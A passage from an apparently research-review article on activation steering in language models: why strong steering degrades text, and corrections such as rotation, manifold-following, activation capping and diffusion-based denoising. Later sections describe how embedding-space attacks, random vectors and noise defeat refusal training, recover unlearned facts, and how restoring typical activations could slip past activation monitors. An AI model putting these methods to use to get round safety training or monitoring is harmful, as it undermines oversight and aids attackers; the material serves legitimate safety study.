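Some vectors avoid low scores at their best strength. Xu and colleagues tested ten AxBench concepts at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. A difference-of-means vector scored 1.06 on the same 0-to-2 scale, and vectors trained by gradient descent scored between 1.45 and 1.65. Ten concepts are a small sample, but all the vectors were added at the same layer, so output quality depends on a vector's direction as well as its length.

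### Damage that standard tests miss

In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) compared adding a trait with removing it for six personas, including "evil", "humorous" and "sycophantic", in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They computed difference-of-means vectors following a procedure by Chen and colleagues (2025), which contrasts five system prompts that induce the trait with five neutral ones.

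In both models and for all six personas, coherence collapsed more steeply and at a smaller steering strength when the vector amplified the trait than when it suppressed it. Izawa and colleagues attribute this to amplification pushing the model towards text it rarely writes, while suppression pushes it towards neutral text. Subtracting the vector from an activation that carries the trait first brings it back towards ordinary activations, and coherence falls when the subtraction goes too far. Their coherence score also penalises hallucinations, which lowers the score of a persona that invents facts, but this would not explain the same pattern for the humorous persona.

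The usual checks on a steered model missed much of the collapse:

- On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, scores changed by no more than 0.5% for every persona except the hallucinating one, even at strengths where the model's text had fallen apart.
- On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, scores fell modestly, and coherence collapsed at smaller strengths.
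- In Qwen2.5-7B, perplexity rose by similar amounts in both directions, although coherence did not.

MMLU probably misses the collapse because each answer is a single letter, so errors can't build up. Izawa and colleagues computed perplexity by running the steered text through the unsteered model, which may assign high probability to repetitive text. A steered model can therefore score well on both and still be unable to write a usable paragraph.

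### The validity-decay model

Xu and colleagues propose a formula for how the wanted trait and general output quality change with m. For each question, they compute the probability the model gives to two matched answers, one showing the trait and one showing its opposite. They measure the trait with the preference log-odds, which is the log of the ratio of the two probabilities. They measure quality with the utility log-odds, which is log(u / (1 − u)), where u is the sum of the two probabilities.

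Suppose a model produces a positive restaurant review with probability 0.06 and a negative one with probability 0.02. The preference is log(0.06/0.02) = 1.10, and the utility is log(0.08/0.92) = −2.44. If strong steering cuts the probabilities to 0.0003 and 0.0001, the preference is still 1.10, but the utility drops to −7.8 because the model now puts nearly all its probability on other text.

In Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, preference rose almost linearly when the steering strength m was small, then levelled off. Utility was highest near m = 0 and fell on both sides before levelling off. The curves had similar shapes when Xu and colleagues scaled a change to the model's weights instead of an added vector.

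Their explanation assumes that activations for inputs the model handles well lie on or near a low-dimensional manifold. Steering moves an activation along a straight line that leaves the manifold, and the later layers decode it less and less reliably. They express this reliability, or validity, as a number between 0 and 1:

D(m) = (1 + (m − m₀)² / L)^(−p)

Here m₀ is the strength at which the line meets the manifold, L sets how far the activation can move before validity falls, and p sets how quickly it falls after that. Positive and negative strengths each get their own m₀, L and p. The two curves are then

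preference log-odds = (a·m + b) · D(m) + c

utility log-odds = b′ · D(m) + c′

The constant a measures how well the steering vector lines up with the direction that represents the preference, and b, c, b′ and c′ are also constants. Utility has no term that grows with m because Xu and colleagues assume the steering vector is roughly perpendicular to the direction that represents utility.

With m₀ = 0, L = 4, p = 1, a = 1 and b = c = 0, the preference is m / (1 + m²/4).

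| Strength m | Validity D(m) | Preference log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 8 | 0.06 | 0.47 |

The model's preference for the trait peaks at m = 2. At m = 4 it is no stronger than at m = 1, but validity is a quarter as high. Past the peak, stronger steering weakens the trait and lowers the quality of the text. Bas and Novak observed a similar rise and fall.

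The formula fits well. R², the share of the variation in a curve that the formula reproduces, was above 0.95 in most settings. The lowest value was 0.83 on the data Xu and colleagues used for their main fits, and R² was 0.70 for one setting on their test set.

However, a good fit is weak evidence for the manifold. Xu and colleagues estimate D from the model's behaviour and do not measure how far a steered activation lies from natural ones. The preference formula also uses nine adjustable parameters to fit one smooth curve. At large m, the term a·m·D(m) scales as m^(1−2p), so it can fall back towards zero (p > 1/2), level off (p = 1/2) or keep rising (p < 1/2). A stronger test would measure that distance at each steering strength, for example with the Mahalanobis distance, and check whether the same relation between distance and validity holds for many vectors.

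The utility measure depends on the probability of two fixed answers, so it falls if the model writes a different but equally good answer. Xu and colleagues also found cases where utility rose slightly when they moved m a little away from 0.

### Normalisation produces the same formula

A simpler cause could be that the added vector makes the original activation a smaller part of the vector after normalisation. Suppose the activation h has length 10 and an added vector perpendicular to it has length 30. Their sum has length √(10² + 30²) = 31.6. Normalisation scales this sum back to the usual length, so everything the model had computed about the question reaches the next block at 10/31.6 = 0.32 of its usual strength.

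The general case gives the same expression as the validity-decay model. Let h⊥ be the part of h perpendicular to v. Then

‖h + m·v‖² = ‖v‖² (m − m₀)² + ‖h⊥‖²

where m₀ is the strength at which the addition exactly cancels the part of h that lies along v. Normalisation divides h + m·v by this length, so it multiplies the original content by a factor proportional to

(1 + (m − m₀)² / L)^(−1/2), with L = ‖h⊥‖² / ‖v‖²

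This is D(m) with p = 1/2. If a later block computes the preference as a projection onto some direction, the result is also proportional to (a·m + b)·D(m), as in the formula by Xu and colleagues. With L = 4 and a = 1, the result is 0.89 at m = 1, 1.41 at m = 2, 1.79 at m = 4 and 1.94 at m = 8. It rises in a nearly straight line, then bends and levels off below 2, like the preference curves that Xu and colleagues measured. This derivation covers only one normalisation step, and a real model has many layers after it, but curves of this shape could appear even if there were no manifold for the activations to leave.

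Crowding out cannot be the whole explanation. Rotating an activation by a given angle always leaves the same share of the original content, so crowding out alone would cause equal damage whatever the direction. But models tolerate much larger rotations along differences between random texts than along difference-of-means directions. Normalisation probably limits how strong any steering can be, and the direction determines how much damage occurs below that limit.

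### Pushed words and noisy vectors

A steering vector may also raise the scores of certain words directly. The residual stream carries the vector to the last layer, where the model compares it with every token's output vector. Suppose the steering vector adds 0.2 to the score of "fish" for each unit of steering strength m, and the right next word normally leads "fish" by 4. At m = 10 the lead is 2, and at m = 20 the two words are equally likely. At m = 30 "fish" leads by 2 and is e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely. The vector adds the same amount at every position, so the model keeps writing "fish".

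This would explain the repetition. It also fits the AxBench result that the concept score kept rising at later layers, where fewer layers remain to process the vector. A judge would still find the concept in a text that mostly repeats its name. That evidence is indirect, however. A direct test would be to compute which tokens the vector favours, check whether the model repeats them, and steer again without the part of the vector that favours them.

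Another possible cause is that the vector contains more than the trait. A difference of means from a small sample includes random differences between the prompts, and steering multiplies these by m as well. This noise shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so with 100 examples instead of 10, m can be about 3.2 times as large before steering adds the same amount of noise. Bas and Novak found a pattern like this. Steering with vectors from larger datasets could be stronger before quality collapsed, even though the raw difference between the two averages became smaller.

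Izawa and colleagues hypothesise that steering in the residual stream amplifies noise because the stream mixes persona information with everything else the model has computed. They located three attention heads in one layer that contribute most to all six personas and added the persona vectors only to the outputs of those heads. In 20 of 24 comparisons, this gave a higher average trait score than steering anywhere else they tried, counting only answers with a coherence of at least 80. For the humorous persona in Qwen2.5-7B, the score was 60.7, compared with 29.6 when they steered the residual stream just after the same attention block.

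Where the vector is added cannot explain the difference between those two numbers. A head's output is added to the residual stream, so adding a fixed vector to the output of three heads has the same effect as adding some other fixed vector to the stream just after that block. Izawa and colleagues in effect steered with a different direction that leaves out what earlier layers and other heads contributed to the difference of means. Their result is good evidence that the off-target part of a steering vector causes much of the damage. Methods that clean up the vector or adjust the steered activation build on the same idea.

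### Recovery in the middle of an answer

Steered models sometimes abandon an answer that has gone wrong and start again. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, asked five models 38 "explain how" questions while adding an SAE direction unrelated to the question. For each direction, they set the strength so that the first attempt scored about 30 out of 100. Another language model split each response into attempts wherever it found an explicit restart.

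In one case, Llama-3.3-70B was asked to explain how to calculate a probability while an added vector steered it toward the topic of body positions. It began by describing standing, sitting and lying, wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and then explained probability. The first attempt scored 0 and the second 75, though the second still contained a stray reference to Snell's law from optics.

Llama-3.3-70B restarted its answer and improved it in 3.8% of 4,877 steered responses. The rate was below 1% in Llama-3.1-8B and three Gemma 2 models, and no restart occurred in 7,892 responses without steering. The largest model recovered most often, but McKenzie and colleagues cannot separate the effect of size from the effects of architecture and training. They also count only explicit restarts, so they miss cases where a model returns to the topic without comment.

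Recovery was most common at steering strengths slightly below the calibrated level. Weaker steering left little to correct, and stronger steering made the output break down into repetition. Recovery also depended heavily on the prompt. When the prompt included an instruction to stop and get back on track whenever the model noticed itself going off-topic, Llama-3.3-70B recovered in 14.8% of responses.

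Models can restart off-topic answers without detecting artificial changes to their activations, though Lindsey (2025) suggests they can sometimes detect such changes. McKenzie and colleagues took the beginnings of off-topic answers and had the unsteered model continue them. It restarted in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of those restarts succeeded. In a matched comparison, the steered model restarted in 2% to 3% of cases, and about half of those restarts succeeded. Reading the off-topic text is enough to trigger a correction, and ongoing steering makes corrections rarer and less successful.

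A further test concerned what happens after the restart. With the same vector active throughout, McKenzie and colleagues scored how relevant the text was under three conditions:

| Text before the scored passage | Average relevance |
|---|---|
| None | 8.7 |
| An on-topic passage of matched length from the unsteered model | 30.4 |
| The steered model's own answer up to and including its restart | 54.5 |

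McKenzie and colleagues conclude that on-topic context explains about half of the improvement after a restart and that something else, perhaps an internal mechanism, explains the rest. Part of the rest could be a selection effect, because the last row includes only cases in which the second attempt was better than the first. This excludes answers that steering pulled off topic again.

The first two rows use the same steering vector, but a good opening more than triples the score. The text a steered model has already written is therefore part of the reason its output degrades. Each off-topic word becomes context for the next one, so a modest push at every token can build up into an answer unrelated to the question.

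### Why no single strength is safe

The strength at which output breaks down differs between vectors, models and stages of one model's training. When McKenzie and colleagues gave every SAE direction the same strength instead of calibrating each one, some directions produced gibberish and others had too little effect. The share of responses with a restart then peaked at 2.7%, compared with 7.4% in the calibrated experiment. Bas and Novak found almost no correlation (−0.045) across 50 behaviours between how well a vector steers and the distance between the positive and negative activations.

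*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) steers saved copies of a model from different points in its training. In Apertus-8B, an "evil" vector at strength 0.5 made the output incoherent in copies trained on 4.2 trillion tokens or fewer, so the experiment used 0.2 for those copies and 0.5 for later ones. One possible reason is that stable regions become sharper during training, as Janiak and colleagues found. If the activations were also shorter early in training, the same vector would have been larger relative to them.

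The effect also varies between inputs to the same model. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, steered Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B on 40 sets of multiple-choice questions. For each question, they measured how the gap between the scores of the two answers changed as m went from −1.5 to 1.5. In several sets, the vector pushed the model towards the wrong answer on almost half of the questions. This failure occurs at modest strengths, so it is different from the collapse of coherence, but it makes the collapse harder to avoid. An experimenter who raises m until the least responsive inputs change will probably steer the others too strongly.

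A steering method that works on one model may do nothing for another. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three methods on up to 36 models from 14 families. One method adds a "function vector", built from the average outputs of selected attention heads on examples of a task, so that the model does the task without seeing examples. These vectors can be short compared with the activations they change, so Da Silva and colleagues tried multipliers from 0.5 to 64. Across the three methods, many models did not improve and some got worse, even after an extensive search for good settings. None of the three methods steers personality or tone, so these failures do not show how often trait vectors would fail on the same models.

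## Steering that keeps activations near the typical region

Several methods steer a model while keeping its activations close to ordinary ones. Besides being useful in practice, they help test why strong steering ruins text. In their validity-decay formula, Xu and colleagues assume that strong steering ruins text by moving activations out of the typical region. If that is right, bringing the activations back should make the text fluent again.

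A fair test compares methods at equal effect, because any correction that partly cancels the steering vector will improve fluency. Researchers therefore run each method at many strengths and plot the trait score against fluency. A correction succeeds if it gives more of the trait at the same fluency.

### Rotating instead of adding

The simplest property to preserve is length. Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*, rotate part of the activation instead of adding a vector to it. They choose a plane in activation space, given by two perpendicular unit vectors b₁ and b₂. The first is a difference-of-means direction for refusal, computed from harmful and harmless instructions. This direction varies somewhat from layer to layer, and b₂ comes from the main direction of that variation. If p is the part of the activation h that lies in the plane, steering to an angle θ gives

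h′ = h − p + ‖p‖ (cos θ · b₁ + sin θ · b₂)

For example, let h = (3, 4, 12) and let the plane be the first two coordinates. Then h has length 13, and its projection p onto the plane has length 5. Steering to 0° gives (5, 0, 12), which also has length 13. Whatever the angle, the third coordinate stays at 12 and the activation moves by at most 10. Adding a vector has no such limit, and a large enough vector can dominate the rest of the activation.

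Vu and Nguyen tested six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, rotating the normalised vector that each attention and feed-forward block receives within a plane. Qwen2.5-7B, asked to create a hoax website, refused at 20° and wrote the site at 200°. The models with at least 7 billion parameters stayed coherent at every angle, but two 3-billion-parameter models wrote incoherent text over a wide range of angles, with stray refusal phrases in other languages. Keeping an activation's length and its components outside the plane unchanged therefore does not guarantee coherent text.

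Vu and Nguyen think several features share the rotation plane in small models. Rotating every token to the same angle may also erase information that later layers normally get from that angle. A variant that rotates only activations with a positive component along b₁ kept the text's perplexity close to normal, but Qwen2.5-3B's benchmark scores still dropped at angles between 160° and 280°.

Rotating activations in a random plane had little effect on refusal in five of the six models, but this is a weak control. In 4,096 dimensions, an activation's projection onto a random plane typically has about √(2/4096) ≈ 2.2% of the activation's length, so the rotation moves the activation by at most about 4.4% of its length. The result does not show that larger norm-preserving changes are harmless.

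### Curves instead of straight lines

For a few simple concepts, researchers know where the ordinary activations lie and can keep a steered activation close to them. When Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?", its activations for the seven answers form a ring in the order of the week. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, 2026) averaged the activations for each answer at layer 28 and fitted a smooth curve through the seven averages. They then replaced the model's activation with points between two days, either along the curve or along a straight line.

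The straight line from Monday to Thursday crosses the empty middle of the ring. If the days were evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, the line's midpoint would be 0.22 from the centre and between 0.8 and 1.2 from each day. The midpoint of the arc would be only 0.45 from Tuesday and Wednesday.

Probability moved steadily from each day to the next along the curve, but jumped between days that are not neighbours along the straight line. Goodfire, the company where many of the researchers work, adds in its summary, *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, that some of the words predicted along the straight line were not days.

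Wurgaft and colleagues added up the distance along each path between the next-token probabilities and those the model gives without intervention. They also worked in reverse, choosing a natural sequence of outputs, searching for activations that would produce it, and checking whether the resulting path followed the fitted curve. In the last two columns below, 1 means a perfect match with the curve.

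| Task | Straying, straight line | Straying, curve | Match with the curve, straight line | Match with the curve, searched path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days of the week | 0.93 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.77 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.75 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 | 0.23 | 0.78 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 | 0.24 | 0.47 |

The paths found by the search followed the curve's bend, though less closely for ages. The search covered only 32 directions, taken from those in which natural activations vary most, so it could not have found a route through unusual parts of the space. The result shows that the curve is a natural route between two answers, but there may be others.

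The curve passes close to the average activation for Tuesday on its way to Thursday, so it is unsurprising that the model predicts Tuesday there. The unrelated words it predicts along the straight line are better evidence that empty regions of activation space harm its predictions.

Steering off the curve can spread a model's predictions too widely rather than produce strange words. In *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues gave a Llama 3.2 model long lists of numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched the distribution. When the mean varied from 300 to 700 and the standard deviation stayed at 100, the activations again formed a curve. The researchers then steered the model from a mean of 300 towards 700. When they steered in a straight line, the predictions were much more spread out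 by the time their mean reached 500. Steering along the curve kept the standard deviation much closer to 100.

One possible reason is that the halfway activation combines the two predictions. An even mixture of distributions centred on 300 and 700, each with a standard deviation of 100, has a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of √(100² + 200²) ≈ 224. Text can also widen the spread of the model's predictions. When the numbers in the list switched from a mean of 300 to 700, the spread widened at once and took about 300 numbers to recover. The straight line therefore leaves the curve for a fixed spread but may still pass near activations that some text produces. Steering has an unwanted side effect in this case, but the output is not erratic.

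Curve-based steering requires a concept whose values and order the researcher already knows, with examples of each value. Wurgaft and colleagues have not tested it on refusal or sycophancy, and they examined only the next token, so their results are little evidence of how fluent a steered paragraph would be. Concepts also interact. Sarfati and colleagues fitted one curve for the mean and another for the spread, but adding the two did not reproduce the activations for combinations of mean and spread. Fitting one surface to all the combinations can work. Wurgaft and colleagues gave a model random walks over arbitrary words arranged in a 5 by 5 grid and fitted a surface to its activations. Moving along one direction of the surface changed the predicted column but not the row, and moving along the other did the reverse.

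### Changing only the activations outside a range

Nobody has mapped the ordinary activations for a broad trait such as honesty, but it is easy to measure each one's projection onto the trait's direction. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, used this projection to decide which tokens to steer. They trained a classifier to separate activations from honest and dishonest answers. One of their methods moves each token on the dishonest side of the classifier's boundary to a target, such as the honest average, and another reflects it across the boundary. Both leave tokens on the honest side unchanged.

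Suppose dishonest answers average −4 along the direction, honest ones average 4, and the boundary is at 0. The table shows where three tokens end up.

| Method | Token at −4 | Token at −0.5 | Token at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 8 to every token | 4 | 7.5 | 13 |
| Move to the honest average | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Reflect across the boundary | 4 | 0.5 | 5 |

Uniform addition pushes the token that was already honest to 13, far beyond the average for honest answers. The other methods leave it at 5.

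Herbster and colleagues told Llama-3.3-70B to hide a mistake it had made and then steered it towards honesty. All three methods raised honesty to between 62 and 77 out of 100, with coherence between 87 and 89. Coherence was similar partly because they chose settings that kept at least 90% of the coherence of an honest, unsteered model. Uniform addition lowered scores on general benchmarks the most, and it led to much more repetition in conversations of five or ten turns. This supports the idea that pushing activations past their ordinary range does damage, but the selective methods also change fewer tokens, so the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

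Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, apply a limit to activations that no one has steered. They asked three chat models to play 275 roles, such as a ghost or a consultant, and subtracted the average activation of full role-play from the average for the model's default answers. The result is a direction, the Assistant Axis, that measures how close the model is to its usual helpful persona. Activation capping sets a minimum τ for the projection onto this axis:

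h′ = h + max(0, τ − h·v) · v

Here v is a unit vector along the axis. If τ is 10, an activation with a projection of 7 moves 3 units along v, and one with a projection of 12 does not change.

Lu and colleagues found that models drift away from the Assistant end in conversations with distressed users or about the model's own nature. They report that capping made harmful or bizarre answers less common without reducing capabilities, and that it also worked against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training) that ask the model to play a character. The activations that capping changes come from ordinary text, so they are reachable. Capping moves them towards what is typical of one kind of text, the model's default answers, so it would probably also interfere with harmless requests, such as playing a pirate.

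The choice of calibration text matters a lot. Lu and colleagues set τ at the 25th percentile of the projections in their calibration data, which was in English. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) extracted the axis separately in 31 languages for Qwen3-32B. The cosine similarity with the English axis ranged from 0.38 for Swahili to 0.91 for Spanish, compared with 0.97 between two independent English runs. Noise explains only a small part of the gap for Swahili, since two Swahili runs had a similarity of 0.89.

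The average default activation was above the English threshold only in English. A cap calibrated on English would therefore change the model's normal state in all 30 other languages, most of all in those with the least text online. Yoo and colleagues measured projections but did not run the cap in each language, so they do not show how much the model's output would suffer. They also used machine translations that no person had checked.

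### A diffusion model of activations

A more general correction needs a description of all ordinary activations at a layer. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained a diffusion model for this purpose in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*. Diffusion models learn to turn random noise into samples that resemble their training data. They trained theirs on one billion activations from the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B as it processed web text, excluding the start token. They also trained several such models for a 1-billion-weight Llama.

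During training, they mix each activation z₀ with random noise ε:

zₜ = (1 − t) · z₀ + t · ε

At t = 0 the mixture is the clean activation, and at t = 1 it is pure noise. The diffusion model learns to predict ε − z₀, the direction from the activation to the noise. Following this prediction backwards in small steps turns noise into an activation.

To correct a steered activation, Luo and colleagues rescale each coordinate to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. They then mix the activation with noise at t = 0.5, use a diffusion model to denoise it to t = 0 in 20 steps, and undo the rescaling. The noise hides the fine details of the steered vector, and the diffusion model replaces them with details that ordinary activations have.

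If activations were Gaussian, the effect would be easy to calculate. Take one principal direction, along which ordinary activations have a standard deviation of s after the rescaling, and let the steered activation lie x away from the average. Mixing with noise gives (x + ε)/2. For ordinary activations, this mixture has a standard deviation of √(s² + 1)/2, and the backward steps stretch or shrink it to s again. The result is

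(x + ε) · s / √(s² + 1)

The correction keeps 95% of the deviation x if s is 3, 71% if s is 1, and 10% if s is 0.1. It therefore preserves a steering vector mainly along the directions in which ordinary activations already vary a lot. This calculation is only a guide, because real activations are not Gaussian and the diffusion model can learn more complicated structure.

The calculation suggests that the correction undoes part of the edit, and the published examples are consistent with this. To reach the same fluency score for positive sentiment, Luo and colleagues used a strength of 1.2 without the correction and 1.6 with it. The correction might almost entirely remove a concept that lies mostly along low-variance directions.

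Luo and colleagues checked the diffusion model itself using the Fréchet distance, which compares the mean and covariance of two samples and is lower when they are more alike. For Llama 8B, the distance from real activations was 5.93 for activations generated from pure noise and 6.91 for SAE reconstructions. Two samples of real activations were 2.60 apart, so the generated activations were closer to real ones than the SAE reconstructions were, but still noticeably different.

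As a more direct check, Luo and colleagues added noise to ordinary activations, denoised them and ran the language model's remaining layers on the result. Llama 8B's loss rose by 0.051, compared with 0.198 for SAE reconstructions. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so it rose by about 5% and 22% respectively. The correction therefore makes the model's predictions slightly worse even when the original activations need no correcting.

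The steering experiments used 500 randomly chosen SAE directions, added at strengths from 0.2 to 2 times the average activation norm. A language model scored each text from 0 to 2 for the concept and for fluency. With the correction, the concept was stronger at the same fluency. In one example, the uncorrected text kept repeating "the determination of the method", while the corrected text was a readable sentence about official testing methods. In a separate test of positive sentiment in the smaller Llama, the correction helped most when the steering vector was at least as long as an average activation.

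That test also provides the strongest evidence that distance from the typical region is part of the cause. Diffusion models trained with more computation described the activations more accurately, and steering with them improved both the concept score and fluency. If distance contributes to the damage, returning activations closer to the typical region should restore more of the text.

The recovery is only partial. In one comparison with SAE directions, fluency at matched strengths was 0.56 out of 2 without the correction and 0.65 with it. The judge also did not score whether answers were relevant to the question. When asked what to do on a trip to Okinawa, the corrected model wrote about the temperature there, and when asked to solve an equation, it made up a history of the equation.

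The correction could also work by cleaning up the steering vector. In the Gaussian case, correcting a steered activation gives the same result as correcting the original activation and then adding a fixed vector, which is the steering vector without its components in low-variance directions. Izawa and colleagues found that removing off-target parts of a steering vector helps on its own. Steering with the cleaned vector and no diffusion model would show how much of the gain comes from cleaning the vector.

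The diffusion model also treats each token separately, and nothing in the method makes neighbouring activations consistent with each other. Each corrected activation may therefore be typical by itself while the sequence as a whole is not. Luo and colleagues list this as a limitation, along with the loss of information caused by the noise.

### Typical activations can still be harmful

Luo and colleagues also applied the correction to steering vectors for evil, sycophantic and hallucinating personas in the chat version of Llama 8B. At the same fluency, the correction made all three traits stronger. For example, they compared two "evil" settings that both had a fluency score of 34 out of 100. Without the correction, the model's answer about punishing criminals was muddled and only partly cruel. With the correction and a stronger vector, the model wrote at length about enjoying the suffering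 of the guilty and the innocent.

The model of ordinary activations learned from web text that includes villains' speeches, threats and abuse, and its training objective does not distinguish cruel text from kind text. Returning an activation to the typical region can therefore make harmful writing more coherent.

As Vu and Nguyen rotated models' activations towards compliance with harmful requests, the perplexity of the answers under the unsteered model fell below its usual level. By that measure, the harmful answers were more ordinary than the refusals. Vu and Nguyen suggest that models learn to write such text in pretraining, and that safety training mostly changes the first few words of an answer without removing the model's ability to write the rest.

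A model can produce harmful output without anyone editing its activations. In one of Lu and colleagues' simulated conversations, Llama 3.3 70B drifted away from its default persona while talking to a distressed user and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts. Its activations were unusual for an assistant, but text alone produced them.

A monitor that flags only atypical activations could miss a model that someone has steered towards harm and then corrected to bring its activations back near the typical region. Methods that restore fluency also make a strongly steered model more useful to an attacker, because without them it loses coherence.

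## Unsafe outputs from optimised embeddings and random perturbations

A model can write coherent harmful text even when its vectors are far from typical, although bringing a steered activation back towards the typical region can make such text more coherent. Researchers have shown this in chat models that normally refuse harmful requests, some by searching for input vectors that make the model comply, and others by adding random vectors or noise and counting how often the model fails to refuse.

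Finding a vector that produces unsafe outputs, whether by search or by training a soft prompt, shows that such vectors exist but not that they are common. Random vectors are not chosen for their effect, so if they make a model comply with harmful requests more often, moving embeddings or activations outside the range that ordinary text produces is enough to weaken refusal.

### Searching for vectors that defeat refusal

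An embedding-space attack is a soft prompt optimised to make a frozen model answer a request it would normally refuse. Gradient descent adjusts the prompt's few input vectors, which need not stay near token embeddings.

Searching for an embedding is much easier than searching for words with the same effect. A gradient can be used to predict how the output will change if a vector moves a little, and a search over embeddings can make that small move. A search over words has to swap one token for another, whose embedding is usually too far away for the prediction to hold, so it has to run the model on many candidates. Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation*, compared running times on open models with fewer than 10 billion weights. Six text-based attacks together took 1,731 seconds per request on average, while an embedding-space attack took about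 5 seconds.

In *Soft Prompt Threats*, Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024) tested the attack on four open models with 7 billion weights each. They counted the attack as successful if the model complied with the request at any point during the search. When they ran a separate search for each request, the attack succeeded on 100% of requests in three models and on at least 99.4% in the fourth, Vicuna.

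This measure is lenient, because one compliant answer among many attempts is enough. The basic test for compliance also checked only that an answer contained no stock refusal phrases, so nonsense would pass. In all four models, answers under attack had lower perplexity than answers to the same requests without the attack, and a separate classifier rated them significantly more toxic in three of the four. Repetitive text can also have low perplexity, but together the two results suggest that the answers were mostly fluent and harmful rather than nonsense. Schwinn and colleagues did not check whether the answers were correct, so the experiment does not show how useful they would be to an attacker.

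These outputs are unsafe but coherent because the search, like ordinary soft-prompt training, moves away from vectors that produce nonsense. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) instead optimises input embeddings to make a model's answers safer, without retraining the model.

Later work by Beyer and colleagues used a stricter test, counting an answer as harmful only if two separate classifiers flagged it. Plain requests succeeded less than 5% of the time on most of the models they tested, while embedding-space attacks often had much higher success rates. Models that were more vulnerable to these attacks also tended to be more vulnerable to text-based ones.

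### Recovering unlearned facts

Unlearning means training a model to forget specific material. Schwinn and colleagues tested a version of Llama 2 7B trained to forget the Harry Potter books. On 55 questions about the books, the original model answered 34.5% correctly and the unlearned model 3.6%. With optimised input vectors, the unlearned model answered 30.9% correctly. The optimisation objective did not contain the answers, so they had to come from the model's weights or from lucky guesses.

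The comparison favours the attack, because a question counted as recovered if any of many attempts produced the right answer, whereas the original model had one try. When Schwinn and colleagues sampled 100 answers to each question from the unlearned model without altering any vector, it reached 27.8%. Most of the recoverable knowledge was therefore accessible through ordinary text. Combining this sampling with the attack gave 38.2%, more than the original model scored in one try.

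The test was repeated on models that had unlearned a set of invented facts. The overlap between the models' words and the correct answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.26–0.28 with ordinary questions to 0.49–0.54 with optimised vectors.

### Random vectors

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *The Rogue Scalpel*, added a fixed random vector to the activations of several chat models as they responded to 100 harmful requests. No model had complied with any of the requests without the vector, but adding it raised compliance to between 1% and 13%, depending on the model and the request. Averaged over 1,000 random vectors and all the requests, the rate was 4.6% for Llama 3.1 8B and 3.8% for Qwen2.5-7B.

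The judge, another language model, had to label incoherent, repetitive or meaningless answers as safe. In Falcon3-7B, compliance rose and then fell as the vector grew longer, because the model began to write nonsense. Human reviewers found that 94% of the answers the judge labelled harmful were harmful. If that precision holds throughout, the 4.6% for Llama falls to about 4.3%.

Korznikov and colleagues chose strengths that had little effect on general ability, and Llama's MMLU accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. MMLU is a weak check because it can miss a collapse of coherence, but the judge's rule accounts for that. Some of the harmful answers were also well organised. In one, the model began with a disclaimer and then complied, and in another it presented its answer as fiction.

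Counting differently gives much higher rates. In *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations*, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025) added random noise at one layer at a time and counted an attack as successful if the model complied with the request for at least one layer. The success rate was 89% for Qwen2.5-7B and 96% for Llama 3.1 8B. A 28-layer model that complied only 8% of the time at each layer, independently, would reach 90% by this count (1 − 0.92²⁸). At the single most vulnerable layer, the rates were 45% for Qwen and 41% for Llama.

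These disturbances are also larger than the paper's phrase "minor latent shifts" suggests. Gu and colleagues rescale the noise so that its coordinates have the same mean and standard deviation as the activation's, which gives the two vectors the same length. Adding a perpendicular vector of equal length turns an activation by 45°, slightly more than the roughly 40° by which Heimersheim and Mendel could rotate GPT-2 small's activations in random directions without much change in its output.

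### Noise at every layer

Unlike a fixed random vector, noise pushes each token in a different direction. Shahani and Scheutz (2025), in *Noise Injection Systemically Degrades Large Language Model Safety Guardrails*, added fresh Gaussian noise to the activations throughout several open models. The noise raised the rate of harmful answers by up to 27%. They kept it below the level at which the text became incoherent and checked answers by hand, because their automatic judge might label incoherent text as harmful.

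The exception was Qwen2.5-7B, which went straight from coherent refusals to incoherent or empty output as the noise increased. Shahani and Scheutz suggest that its reinforcement learning, which rewarded harmlessness, built refusal more deeply into the weights. The results with random vectors count against this, since the same model complied with some harmful requests under a fixed random vector. Qwen2.5 may resist a perturbation that varies from token to token better than a fixed one, or the range of noise that breaks refusal without breaking the text may be too narrow to find easily.

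Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Fragile*, measured how much the result depends on the judge. They added noise of increasing size to the activations of Llama 3 8B and scored its answers in three ways. The HarmBench classifier checks whether an answer carries out the request, Llama Guard 3 is a general safety classifier, and the last column counts answers that contain no stock refusal phrase. Perplexity is the noisy model's score on ordinary text, and accuracy is the average over 11 standard tasks.

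| Noise | Perplexity | Accuracy | HarmBench classifier | Llama Guard 3 | No refusal phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3 | 67.8% | 10.7% | 8.3% | 13.3% |
| Lowest | 9.6 | 65.0% | 14.2% | 12.0% | 16.5% |
| Lower middle | 12.3 | 60.6% | 20.3% | 19.3% | 23.7% |
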